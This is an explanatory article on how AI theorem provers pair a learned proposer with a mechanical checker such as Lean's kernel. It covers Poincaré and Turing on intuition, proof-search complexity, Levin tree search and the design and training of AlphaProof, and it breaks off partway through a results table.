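# Intuition and Mechanical Checking in AI Mathematics: Who Does What, and Whether Errors Stay Contained

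## What are the two jobs, and why separate them?

AI systems that do mathematics usually have two parts with separate jobs. The proposer, most often a large language model, suggests steps, whole proofs or answers, with no guarantee that they are right. The checker is a program that decides mechanically whether a proof follows the rules of logic. It works only on formal proofs, which are written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. An informal proof, written in the ordinary prose of journals and textbooks, must first be translated into such a language. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, has both parts.

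The checker is usually part of a proof assistant, software that people or AI systems use to write and check formal proofs. Most of the recent AI provers use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013; Rocq and Isabelle are older alternatives. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had translated all its results into Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the next day, nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more because AI can generate it.

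### A small theorem in Lean

The sum of two even integers is even. ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin, uses this fact to introduce newcomers to Lean. A version with slightly different names and commands looks like this:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement. It introduces two integers `m` and `n`, gives the names `hm` and `hn` to the assumptions that each is even, and ends with the conclusion that `m + n` is even. The remaining lines are the proof. Each is a tactic, a command that advances a formal proof by one step or by many automated ones. While someone writes the proof, Lean displays the proof state, which consists of the assumptions available and the goals still to prove. Before the first tactic it looks like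 this:

```
m n : ℤ
hm : Even m
hn : Even n
⊢ Even (m + n)
```

Mathlib, the library of definitions and proved theorems that Lean users share, defines an even number as one of the form r + r. The two `obtain` lines unpack that definition, so that m = s + s and n = t + t for some integers s and t. The goal is now to find a number whose double is m + n, and `use s + t` supplies one. This leaves the equation m + n = (s + t) + (s + t) to prove. The `rw` line replaces m and n with their expressions in s and t, and `ring`, an automated tactic for algebra, rearranges the terms. No goals are left, so the proof is complete.

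Now suppose someone tries to finish at the very start with `exact hm`, which offers the assumption that m is even as a proof of the goal. Lean rejects the step with an error:

```
type mismatch
  hm
has type
  Even m
but is expected to have type
  Even (m + n)
```

A rejection means that this text does not prove this goal, but the goal may still be true. Marasingha (2020), in *mathematics in lean error*, posted a similar error message after running a line from a Lean textbook. The line was meant to prove that every set is a subset of itself, which is true, and putting `by exact` in front of it made it pass. Some tactics, however, can show that a goal is false. One called `decide` evaluates simple statements, and using it on 1 ≠ 1 produces an error message that the proposition is false.

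A different mistake produces no error. After the two `obtain` lines, Lean accepts `use s` and displays the new goal m + n = s + s, which holds only when n is 0. The proof is now stuck, and no rule of logic identifies the step where it went wrong. A person or a program has to choose s + t from all the numbers one could try.

That choice is the proposer's job. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the basic scheme, which is older than today's language models. A trained model takes the proof state as input and produces a policy, the probabilities it assigns to possible next steps. A search procedure tries the more probable steps, and the proof assistant shows how each one changes the goal. Many newer systems write a whole proof at once and revise it using the error messages, but the proof assistant still determines whether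 the proof is valid.

### Why only a small core needs trust

Tactics are programs, some of them large, and large programs have bugs. If a theorem were only as reliable as the tactics used to prove it, a user would have to trust `ring`, every other piece of automation in Mathlib, and now a language model as well. Lean avoids this by requiring every tactic to produce its output in a common form.

Lean treats each statement as a type, roughly like "integer" or "list" in a programming language, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, called a proof term. In a minimal example from Tan, the assumption `h` is that a = b and the goal is b = a. The tactic `exact h.symm` produces the term `h.symm`, which reverses the equality in `h` and so has type b = a. Lean can therefore check a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement being proved.

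The kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that must be trusted, does this final check. According to Lean's language reference, it does nothing else, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system. A faulty tactic can waste time or fail on a goal it should have solved, but if it builds an invalid term, the kernel rejects the term.

The kernel therefore applies the same rules to a proof whether it comes from a person, an automated theorem prover (a program that searches for proofs using fixed logical rules and hand-written heuristics), or a language model that makes up lemmas. This is why a tool as unreliable as a language model can be used to produce proofs at all. People designed this arrangement decades before anyone had language models in mind.

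Two lines of work led to this separation. In the first, Robin Milner and colleagues at Edinburgh built a proof assistant called LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) in the 1970s. Its programming language had a data type for theorems, and only the functions for the basic rules of inference could create objects of that type. Users could write proof-finding code as long and careless as they liked, but it had to call those functions to produce a theorem. This is called the LCF approach, and Isabelle descends from it.

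Nicolaas de Bruijn, who started the Automath project in Eindhoven in the late 1960s, had the system write out the complete proof as an object that a separate program can recheck. That program can be simple enough for a sceptic to write their own. Later authors named this requirement the de Bruijn criterion. An LCF-style system can discard a proof once it has the theorem, because the way the system constructed the theorem guarantees that it is valid. De Bruijn's scheme keeps the proof for others to examine, and Rocq and Lean follow this approach by keeping proof terms.

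The criterion is more useful when someone actually writes the second checker. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) produced the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one. It can verify all of Mathlib and takes between 20% and 50% longer than the original. Because it is written in Lean, people can also prove theorems about it, and the paper includes correctness proofs for parts of it. Kernels have had faults, but people can at least read a small kernel closely and write a second version of it.

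According to Lean's reference page on validating proofs, the tick marks in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the formal statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what its author had in mind, so people have to judge that. A reader commenting on the Computational Complexity post wrote that unless you know Lean, you don't know what you have formalized.

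A smaller trap is that Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a proof they have not found yet, and the ticks appear even if an earlier lemma that the theorem relies on ends that way. However, Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom, and the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. Three of these are standard, and any others are additional assumptions that the proof relies on.

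### Poincaré and Turing on the same division

Mathematicians described this division of labour before computers existed. Henri Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, called logic the instrument of demonstration and intuition the instrument of invention. Logic, Poincaré wrote, opens a thousand safe roads but does not show which of them leads to the goal. The essay compares this to watching chess, where someone who knows only the rules can confirm that every move is legal, but understanding the game also requires knowing why the player chose one legal move over another. The step `use s` in the proof above is legal but serves no purpose.

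Poincaré also said that intuition gives no certainty, and explained how it goes wrong. Some continuous functions have no derivative, but earlier mathematicians thought it evident that all of them do, because every curve seemed to have a tangent. Nobody can imagine a line without any width, so people imagine thin bands instead. A straight band can always overlap a curved one slightly without crossing it, so a tangent always seems to exist.

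Poincaré also discusses Dirichlet's principle, which says that a certain integral reaches a minimum. Many theorems of mathematical physics rest on it. The old argument was that the integral can never vanish and so must have a smallest value. This does not follow. For example, 1/x is positive for every positive x and comes as close to 0 as one likes, yet it has no smallest value. Mathematicians later proved the principle rigorously, though the proof was long. Intuition had reached a true conclusion by a bad argument, whereas in the case of the tangents the conclusion was false. A checker would reject both arguments, and no one could learn from the rejections which conclusion was true.

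Alan Turing (1939), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, divided the work differently, into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition consists of making spontaneous judgements that do not result from conscious reasoning and are "often but by no means invariably correct". For instance, someone may simply see that every positive integer factors into primes in only one way. A detailed proof of this also needs intuitive judgements, but each is less open to doubt than the original one. Ingenuity consists of arranging propositions, figures and drawings so that the remaining intuitive steps are hard to doubt.

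A formal logic reduces the need for new intuition, because we have to judge the validity of its rules of inference by intuition only once. Ingenuity then consists of choosing the more useful steps among those the rules permit. In 1931, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem ended some people's hope that a finite set of rules could replace intuition entirely, since any consistent system of mechanical rules that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved.

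Ingenuity, on the other hand, is dispensable in principle. A machine can list everything that follows from the rules until it reaches the theorem being sought. As Turing put it, "In this way ingenuity is replaced by patience." This is exhaustive search, which tries every candidate in some order with no learned preference among them. If a proof exists, the machine will eventually find it. Turing assumed unlimited patience, which is reasonable in a paper about what logic can do but doesn't help anyone who needs the answer within a limited time.

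Turing then asked what a logic should look like if some of its steps must remain intuitive. It should make clear which steps those are and rely on intuition as little as possible. Above all, it should give correct results whenever the intuitive steps are correct. Lean's list of axioms is a modest version of the same idea, because it names whatever a proof assumes beyond the usual rules.

In a footnote, Turing set aside the faculty he considered most important, the ability to tell interesting topics from dull ones. A proof checker still can't make that distinction. Alex Kontorovich, a Rutgers mathematician who advises the organisation that develops Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will certify 17 plus 18 equals 35 like any other theorem, and that taste remains up to mathematicians.

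Eight years later Turing took up the question of mistakes in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about an electronic computer then under construction. He considered an argument against intelligent machines. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort all formulas correctly into provable and unprovable. A machine built for the task must therefore sometimes give no answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision in the end. Turing replied that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." In fairness, he argued, the machine should be allowed an occasional wrong answer too, since mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people readily forgive them.

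Turing added that several mathematical theorems show almost exactly that. He needed the "almost" because the theorems rule out only a machine that always answers and is never wrong. A machine that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer is still possible, and it could prove a great deal.

Joining a proposer to a checker produces a machine of that type, which outputs either a valid proof or nothing. The proposer can be wrong any number of times, because the checker discards its failures. Turing's sentence still describes the proposer well, since a model that suggested only steps it could guarantee would never suggest anything bold. But the pair can be far more reliable than the proposer alone, provided that the checker's kernel is sound and the statement being proved is the right one.

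### What "intuition" means when said of a model

Intuition, for people and programs alike, here means judging that a statement is true or a step is promising without deriving it. This is broader than Turing's usage. Turing would have called the choice of `use s + t` ingenuity, since it picks one legal step among many, while Poincaré saw choosing the route of a proof as the purpose of intuition. A language model makes both kinds of judgement. It ranks possible tactics, and when asked whether a conjecture holds, it often answers without a proof.

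Here, "intuition" means only that when a person or a machine makes a judgement, the support for it falls short of a proof. People also associate the word with an experience, the feeling of seeing that something must be so. A set of probabilities over tactics is no evidence of that experience, so using the word for both doesn't justify conclusions about minds.

Poincaré also worried that the word "intuition" covers many different ideas, and distinguished several of them. One is the appeal to the senses and the imagination, which misled people about tangents. Another is generalization from earlier cases, as in the experimental sciences. A third is the intuition of pure number, which underlies proof by induction and which Poincaré thought could not mislead us. What a model learns from training on existing proofs seems closest to generalization from earlier cases, which Poincaré thought could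 not give certainty. The resemblance is loose, and it doesn't show that models and people make the same mistakes.

Models that write out pages of reasoning before they answer are harder to classify under the definition, because a long chain of argument looks like a derivation. Turing's remark about prime factorization is useful here. A detailed informal proof breaks one large intuitive judgement into many small ones that are easier to defend, but it still depends on all of them. The same is true of a model's written reasoning until a checker has verified a formal version. That reasoning may deserve a good deal more confidence than a bare guess, but how much more has to be measured.

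Whether separating the two jobs is worthwhile depends on two questions. The first is when a learned proposer can find proofs that exhaustive search would not reach in a reasonable time. Without that advantage the proposer is unnecessary, because exhaustive search needs no intuition and eventually finds any proof that exists. The second is whether the checker catches all the errors the proposer will inevitably make.

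## Why does a good guess save so much search?

Exhaustive search requires only a way to put all possible proofs in order. Turing (1936) gave one in a footnote to *On Computable Numbers*. He wrote each proof as a series of choices between 0 and 1, put a 1 in front, and read the result as a binary number. A machine can then work through the proofs in numerical order until it reaches the required one, if there is one.

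A proof that takes 100 of these choices has a number above 2^100, which is about 10^30. A machine that tried a billion proofs a second would need about 40 trillion years to reach it, and each additional choice would double that time.

### No point at which to give up

The wait is hard to plan for because the machine cannot always work out when to stop. In 1936 Alonzo Church, in *A Note on the Entscheidungsproblem*, and Alan Turing separately proved that no mechanical method can determine, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it has a proof. First-order logic is the standard logic of "not", "and", "for all" and "there exists". For each computing machine, Turing constructed a formula that is provable exactly when the machine at some point prints a 0. He had already shown that no method can predict, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0.

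No computable rule can give, for every statement, a length within which a proof must appear if one exists. With such a rule, a machine could check every text up to that length, and if none was a proof, the statement would have no proof. This would be a mechanical method for deciding provability, which Church and Turing showed cannot exist.

*Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) gives a limit on the length of the proof a search can find. It uses the Busy Beaver function, which gives the most that any program of a certain length can produce before it stops. A program that searches for a proof of a given statement is fairly short, and if it ever stops, the proof it finds can be no longer than the Busy Beaver value for the program's length. But the function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so no program can calculate the limit, and it is useless in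 practice.

A machine can look for proofs of a statement and its negation at the same time. Turing pointed out that this would settle every question if each statement were either provable or refutable. Gödel had shown that some are neither. So when a search has run for a year without result, the statement may be false, may be unprovable, or may have a proof the machine would find tomorrow.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

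In a letter to John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) considered proofs whose length is limited in advance. Given a formula and a number n, a machine can always try every text of n symbols to determine whether one of them proves the formula. Gödel let φ(n) be the number of steps the best possible machine needs for the hardest formula, and asked how fast φ(n) grows.

With 50 different symbols, there are about 10^170 texts of 100 symbols. Gödel considered the possibility that the number of steps, φ(n), grows only in proportion to n or n². For n = 100, n² is 10,000. In Gödel's terms, the number of steps would fall from N, the number of candidates, to log N or (log N)².

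Gödel wrote that such a machine would have "consequences of the greatest importance". A mathematician with a yes-or-no question could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. The machine could replace all the mathematician's thinking on such questions except the choice of axioms. Gödel thought this entirely possible, since other finite problems allow savings of that size.

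The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart (2010), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, writes that the letter's question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Here "quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is easy to check, but there are too many groups of 300 to try them all.

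*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) explains that Gödel's problem is NP-complete, so a quick method for solving it would give a quick method for every problem in NP. Gödel's machine would therefore prove that P equals NP. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proved a claim from Gödel's letter that the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to n. This lower bound is far below the number of steps exhaustive search takes. As long as P versus NP is open, nobody can rule out a fast general method for finding proofs.

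Buss also argues that no such method exists. Discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even when they work together. Some of that difficulty appears in questions about proofs of moderate length, so no machine can answer all those questions quickly. The premise that discovery is inherently difficult is the weak point, because it generalizes from experience. Things that have been hard for everyone so far might be easy with an undiscovered method.

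Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes lowering the estimated probability that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that one standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Aaronson raised it to 96% in November 2026, when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but would not guess when P versus NP itself might be settled. The Computational Complexity post advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon.

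P versus NP concerns the hardest statements of each length. The theorems people want to prove may be much easier, and many resemble theorems that already have proofs. A learned policy can use this resemblance.

### What a policy saves

A policy gives a probability to each step in a proof n. The product of these probabilities, π(n), is the chance that a program choosing each step at random according to the policy will write exactly that proof.

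Suppose the program keeps making fresh attempts until one succeeds, and let E be the average number it needs. It always makes the first attempt, which fails with probability 1 − π(n) and leaves the program back where it started. So E = 1 + (1 − π(n))E, which gives E = 1/π(n). After 1/π(n) attempts, there is still about a 37% chance that all of them have failed, and it takes three times as many to bring that down to 5%.

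Suppose a proof has ten steps, with 50 tactics to choose from at each step, and only one sequence of tactics works. There are 50^10 sequences, or about 9.8 × 10^16. The table compares three policies, with times for a computer that checks 1,000 complete attempts a second.

| Probability given to the right steps | π(n) | Average attempts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 for each step | 1.0 × 10^-17 | 9.8 × 10^16 | 3 million years |
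| 0.3 for each step | 5.9 × 10^-6 | 170,000 | under 3 minutes |
| 0.3 for nine steps, one in a million for the other | 2.0 × 10^-11 | 5 × 10^10 | 1.6 years |

The policy in the second row fails to choose the right tactic 70% of the time. But 0.3 is 15 times as large as 1/50, and over ten steps that advantage multiplies to 15^10, or nearly 600 billion. Small improvements compound in the same way. Raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.4 at every step cuts the average number of attempts from 170,000 to about 9,500.

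The number of attempts still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The policy only slows the growth, as if there were about three tactics to choose from at each step instead of 50. A proof of 20 steps, with a 0.3 probability of choosing the right tactic at each, would take 29 billion attempts. If someone or something can guess the right way to split it into two lemmas of ten steps each, the program can prove them separately, in about 340,000 attempts altogether. This works because the checker can confirm the first lemma before the program starts on the second.

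### Searching a tree instead of starting again

Independent attempts at a proof repeat a lot of work because many begin with the same steps. A tree search avoids this by recording the partial proofs it has reached and choosing which one to extend next. Always extending the most probable one can fail completely, as Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) showed in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*. In their example, one branch keeps a probability of 1/2 however far it is extended, so the search never reaches a solution elsewhere that has probability 1/4. A policy for Lean could create such a branch by turning a + b into b + a and back again, if it gave each further swap a probability of 1.

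Their remedy, Levin tree search, adapts a method that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Each partial proof gets a cost of d(n)/π(n), where d(n) is its depth, the number of steps taken so far, and the search always extends the cheapest one. Orseau and colleagues proved that it reaches a complete proof n after examining at most d(n)/π(n) partial proofs. (The count here leaves out the empty proof at the start. They include it, which adds one to the depth.)

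The search examines at most C partial proofs, where C is the finished proof's depth d divided by its probability π. Each extra step raises the depth and cannot raise the probability, so d/π only increases along a branch, and everything the search examines before the finished proof has a ratio of at most C. If m is the partial proof at the end of an examined branch, then d(m) is at most C × π(m), and the branch contains only d(m) partial proofs. Adding up all the branches gives at most C times the sum of the probabilities at their ends. Each partial proof divides its probability among its continuations, so that sum cannot exceed 1 and the total is at most C.

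In the ten-step example with probability 0.3, C is 1.7 million partial proofs. Sampling takes about the same work on average, 170,000 attempts of up to ten steps each, whereas Levin tree search never exceeds C. Both results hold for any policy. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies the Levin rule to the probabilities that a language model assigns to steps of written reasoning. AlphaProof chooses its branches by a different rule.

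A policy that rates every choice as equally likely saves almost no search. *Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) calculates this for a tree with two choices at each step. To reach one particular node ten steps down, the search has to examine about 930 nodes, and the tree has only 1,023 nodes at shallower depths.

Sampling does better than Levin tree search when a theorem has many proofs, as most do in Lean, where one can often reorder steps or use a different lemma. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then the total probability of all the proofs that are short enough. Orseau and colleagues consider a case where half of all sequences of a certain length succeed, though each is very unlikely on its own. Sampling needs two attempts on average, while Levin tree search first works through all the shorter sequences, about a million of them if the length is 20. Levin tree search must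 also store what it has examined, whereas sampling stores only the current attempt.

The same paper tested these methods on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Levin tree search with equal probabilities, limited to 100,000 positions per level, solved 88 of 1,000 levels. With a trained neural network as its policy, it solved all 1,000 and examined 6.6 million positions in total, against 94 million for the unguided search. The comparison slightly favors the network, because the guided search spent more than half of its positions on two levels, well past the unguided search's limit of 100,000 per level. Sampling a single attempt per level from the network solved 669 levels, and sampling up to 200 attempts solved 881.

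The network had learned from 3.5 billion steps of practice, so it saves steps overall only if it is used on many puzzles. But exhaustive search would take as many steps to reach depth 16 on a single level, and solutions usually take more than 30 moves. Good guidance does not have to be learned. LAMA, a planning program that uses hand-designed rules and no training, also solved all 1,000 levels, searching 3.2 million positions.

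### False proofs and missed proofs

A proposer with a checker can go wrong in two ways. It can accept a proof of something false, or it can miss a proof that exists. With a sound checker and the right statement, the policy affects only the second, so a million bad guesses waste a million attempts' worth of computing time and do nothing to help a falsehood pass. (With a faulty checker, every extra attempt is another chance to exploit the fault.)

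Missed proofs are harder to deal with. The policy in the last row of the table is as good as the one above it on nine of the ten steps but has a blind spot on the other, and its search takes 300,000 times as long. Anyone who stopped that search after a day would have found no proof, even though the theorem is true. A checker can't fix this, because it can only be used on proofs that have been found.

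Language models do miss proofs that are within reach. Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, on the 244 competition problems in the test set of miniF2F, a standard benchmark for provers. With one attempt per problem it proved 55.7% of them, and with five attempts 71.7%. If every problem had the same 55.7% chance of success on each independent attempt, five attempts would have solved about 98%. The chance evidently varies a great deal from problem to problem, and for some it is close to zero. (Attempts that resembled each other would also lower the figure.)

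One of those problems is to prove that a number above 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. All five attempts failed at the same step, because an automated tactic could not show that the cube root is less than 4 if the number is less than 64. Acharya and colleagues then ran a search that keeps the steps Lean has accepted and gives the model Lean's error messages. The search proved the bound differently, using the fact that larger numbers have larger cubes. Across the test set, it found proofs for 37 of the 69 problems that five attempts had left unsolved. The error messages helped by showing where an attempt had failed, but the model had to supply the new argument.

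A precaution that takes less computation is to keep the policy from ruling out any step. Orseau and colleagues suggest mixing it with a uniform policy, which treats all steps alike. Suppose the program in the worked example picks one of the 50 tactics at random in 1% of steps and otherwise follows its policy. The neglected step then has a probability of about one in 5,000, and the average falls from 50 billion attempts to about 275 million, which takes three days instead of 1.6 years. On a theorem without a blind spot, the mixture needs only about 10% more attempts. In the Sokoban test, choosing at random 1% of the time cut the total from 6.6 million positions to 5.0 million, although the easier levels took longer.

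This works because the right step was on the list of 50. Real Lean tactics often contain an expression that the proposer has to make up, like the s + t in `use s + t`. There are infinitely many such expressions, so any policy must give most of them almost no probability. Mixing in random choices therefore does little for a proof that depends on a long and unfamiliar expression.

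## How does AlphaProof combine guessing with checking?

AlphaProof dates from 2024, and newer systems have overtaken it. It is still a useful example because *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how its learned guesses, its search and Lean fit together, and measures what more training and more search each add. The design follows AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. A neural network suggests moves and judges positions, and a tree search uses those suggestions and judgments to decide where to look next. In AlphaProof, the positions are proof states and the moves are tactics.

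### What the network predicts

The network is a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It takes the proof state as text and has two outputs. The first is a policy, from which AlphaProof draws six tactics at a time. The second is a value, which estimates how far the proof is from complete.

To measure that distance, Hubert and colleagues treat proving as a game in which each tactic has a reward of −1. The return from a state is the sum of the rewards until the proof is complete, so a value of −10 means the network predicts that the proof needs ten more tactics. Shorter proofs score higher, so training favors them.

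A single tactic can do a large part of a proof. Problem 2 of the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives four positive numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d is less than 1. AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, has two tactics. The first uses a weighted form of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM) to show that a^a · b^b · c^c · d^d is at most a² + b² + c² + d², which leaves an inequality between polynomials to prove. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automated tactic for such inequalities, and gives it some expressions to use, including the cubes of a − b, b − c and c − d. The network proposed the AM-GM inequality and the expressions, `nlinarith` did the algebra, and the kernel checked the result.

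### How the search picks a tactic

The search proceeds in passes, which Hubert and colleagues call simulations. Each one starts from the statement to be proved and moves down the tree of partial proofs. At every state s it follows the tactic a with the highest score under a rule known as PUCT:

```
Q(s,a) + c(s) × π(a|s)^(1/τ) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (N(s,a) + 1)
```

Q(s,a) is high for tactics that seem close to finishing the proof. If the search currently estimates that the goal needs k tactics, starting with a, then Q is 0.99^(k−1). This is 1 for a single remaining tactic, about 0.91 for ten and 0.37 for a hundred.

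Everything after the plus sign is a bonus for tactics that the search has tried less often. N(s,a) counts the earlier simulations that took tactic a from state s, and the sum under the root is the total of these counts for all the tactics b tried there. The bonus for a shrinks each time the search tries a and grows each time it tries another tactic from s. The factor c(s) scales the bonus and grows with the number of visits to s, from about 0.03 after 100 visits to 0.7 after 3,200. The search therefore follows its estimates closely at first and tries a wider range of tactics if it still hasn't found a proof.

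The remaining factor is the policy's probability π(a|s), which the search flattens by raising it to the power 1/τ. Hubert and colleagues set τ, the "temperature", to 200. This turns 0.3 into 0.994 and 0.003 into 0.971, so a tactic that the policy rates a hundred times as likely gets almost no extra bonus. The policy has its effect earlier, by determining which six tactics the search considers. The search then chooses among them mainly by their value estimates.

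Suppose a state has had 100 visits. Tactic A received 91 of them and seems to lead to a proof in 5 steps, while tactic B received 9 and seems to need 20. Their scores are about 0.96 and 0.86, so the search continues with A. If A's route then turns out to need at least 25 steps, its score falls to 0.79 and the search switches to B. Levin tree search can't do this, because it ranks partial proofs only by depth and probability, which never change.

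When a simulation reaches a state that the search has not expanded, AlphaProof draws six tactics and Lean runs each one. AlphaProof discards those that produce an error or contain `sorry`, and merges those that lead to the same state. The network then estimates the value of the new state, and the search uses this to update its estimates for every state along the path.

An illegal tactic therefore uses one call to Lean, and the search does not continue from it. Lean accepts a legal but useless tactic, like `use s` in the proof about even numbers, so only a low value estimate can steer the search away from it.

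AlphaProof's first six tactics at a state may not include the right one, especially if it contains an unusual expression. It can draw six more, a method called progressive sampling, when n ≤ 0.01 × N^0.6, where n is the number of times it has drawn tactics at that state and N is the number of visits. With these settings, the second draw comes after about 2,150 visits and the third after about 6,800. A search of 300 simulations therefore never gets a second draw at any state, so if the first six tactics at a state are all wrong, it will find no proof through that state. Starting an independent search helps because it draws new tactics.

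AlphaProof keeps one search tree for the whole proof attempt and can return to any earlier state. It can do this because it has no opponent, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move and wait for the reply.

### Goals that split in two

Some tactics divide a goal into several. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into the separate goals P and Q, both of which must be proved. Hubert and colleagues represent such a split with an AND node in the tree, and AlphaProof searches for a proof of each subgoal separately.

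The value of an AND node is that of its lowest-valued subgoal, the one with the longest remaining proof. Suppose one split leaves subgoals needing 2 and 12 tactics, and another leaves two needing 7 each. Both total 14, but the first split has a value of −12 and the second −7, so the search favors the second. Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum over the sum in order to favor even splits.

The arithmetic of random sampling supports that choice. If the policy gives each correct tactic a probability of 0.3, a 12-step proof takes about 1.9 million attempts on average, while two separate 7-step proofs take about 9,000 in total. When branches differ in length, the longest accounts for almost all the attempts.

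At an AND node, the selection rule replaces Q with 1 − Q, which sends the search to the unproved subgoal that looks hardest. If that subgoal has no proof, working on the easier ones first would have wasted time.

### Why there is a final check

During the search, AlphaProof's Lean environment uses shortcuts that would be unsound in a finished proof. It isolates one subgoal by filling in the others with a private axiom, `internalSorry`, that proves anything. To attempt a disproof, it uses another private axiom to turn a goal into its negation. This second axiom states that α follows whenever α implies a falsehood. It is contradictory, since a falsehood implies itself and the axiom would therefore prove it.

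Making the axioms private makes the network less likely to use them elsewhere, but a separate check at the end guarantees that the finished proof doesn't rely on them. AlphaProof writes the complete statement and proof to a file and runs the ordinary Lean program on it, so the kernel checks the whole proof again. Another command confirms that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and would reveal either shortcut if it were still in the proof.

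### Learning from 80 million statements

Training began with about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical text. The network then learned to imitate human authors from 300,000 examples in Mathlib, each pairing a proof state with the tactic the author applied to it. From these examples, it learned Lean's syntax and got a first idea of how long proofs are.

The main stage was reinforcement learning, in which AlphaProof attempted problems and the network learned from the successes. This required far more problems than people had written in Lean, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, usually several for each problem. This took about 100,000 TPU days, where one TPU day is one of Google's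 AI chips running for a day. The reinforcement learning took about 80,000 TPU days.

Many of these statements differ in meaning from the original problems. Suppose the problem is to show that n² ≥ n for every positive integer n, and the translator writes n² > n. The new statement is false, since 1² = 1. AlphaProof chooses at random whether to try to prove or disprove a statement. If it tries to disprove this one, it succeeds by taking n = 1, and the network learns from that correct proof even though the translation was wrong.

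The mistranslation does no harm because Lean determines the outcome, not the original problem. If training had labelled every translation "true" because the original was true, the network would have learned something false from this one. When a problem asked for an answer, the translator had to insert one into the statement. A wrong answer also does no harm, because it just produces a statement to disprove.

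Bad translations can still waste computing time. To limit this, a program called the matchmaker chooses which statements to attempt. It gives full weight to new statements and to those that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. It gives a thousandth of that weight to statements that AlphaProof proves every time, and it permanently drops those that AlphaProof has disproved. Repeated failure lowers a statement's priority but raises the number of simulations for the next attempt, from 250 up to a limit of 16,000.

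Mistranslations also change what the network trains on. The translator did worst on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, so the network probably had fewer accurately translated problems to learn from in that subject.

The network trains only on proofs and disproofs that Lean has accepted, mixed with 10% human examples from Mathlib, so Lean also keeps the proposer's errors out of the training data. But the network learns its values only from states on the way to a finished proof. It never trains on dead ends, even though it has to recognize them during the search.

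### Practising on one problem

When a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof continues to train, which Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, following 791 examples of how to simplify a problem, generalize it, propose a lemma or find an analogy. Another program makes systematic changes to the assumptions and the conclusion. The most promising variants serve as starting points for more. This repeats for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands of variants.

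A copy of the network then goes through the same training loop, but only on these variants and the original problem. A false or pointless variant does no harm, for the same reason that a mistranslation does none. Training ends as soon as AlphaProof proves the original.

AlphaProof trains on variants of a problem to change its policy, because a larger search does little to make up for tactics the policy neglects. A proof of an easier variant may use such a tactic, and learning from that proof makes the policy more likely to try it. Hubert and colleagues compare this to George Pólya's advice to students to try a related problem when they are stuck.

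### What comes from guidance and what from search

Hubert and colleagues tested versions of the network from different stages of training on past IMO problems. The final version solved about 30% of them with only 300 simulations, a level that earlier versions did not reach even with vastly more. This result would be expected if small improvements in the policy multiply over the steps of a proof. It also means that more training reduces the amount of search needed later.

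The problems came from formal-imo, a set of 258 past IMO problems that excludes geometry. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark* explains that the formal statements include the answer wherever a problem asks for one, so the scores measure only proving. The table gives the percentages Hubert and colleagues report for the final network.

| Average computing per problem | All | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
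|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
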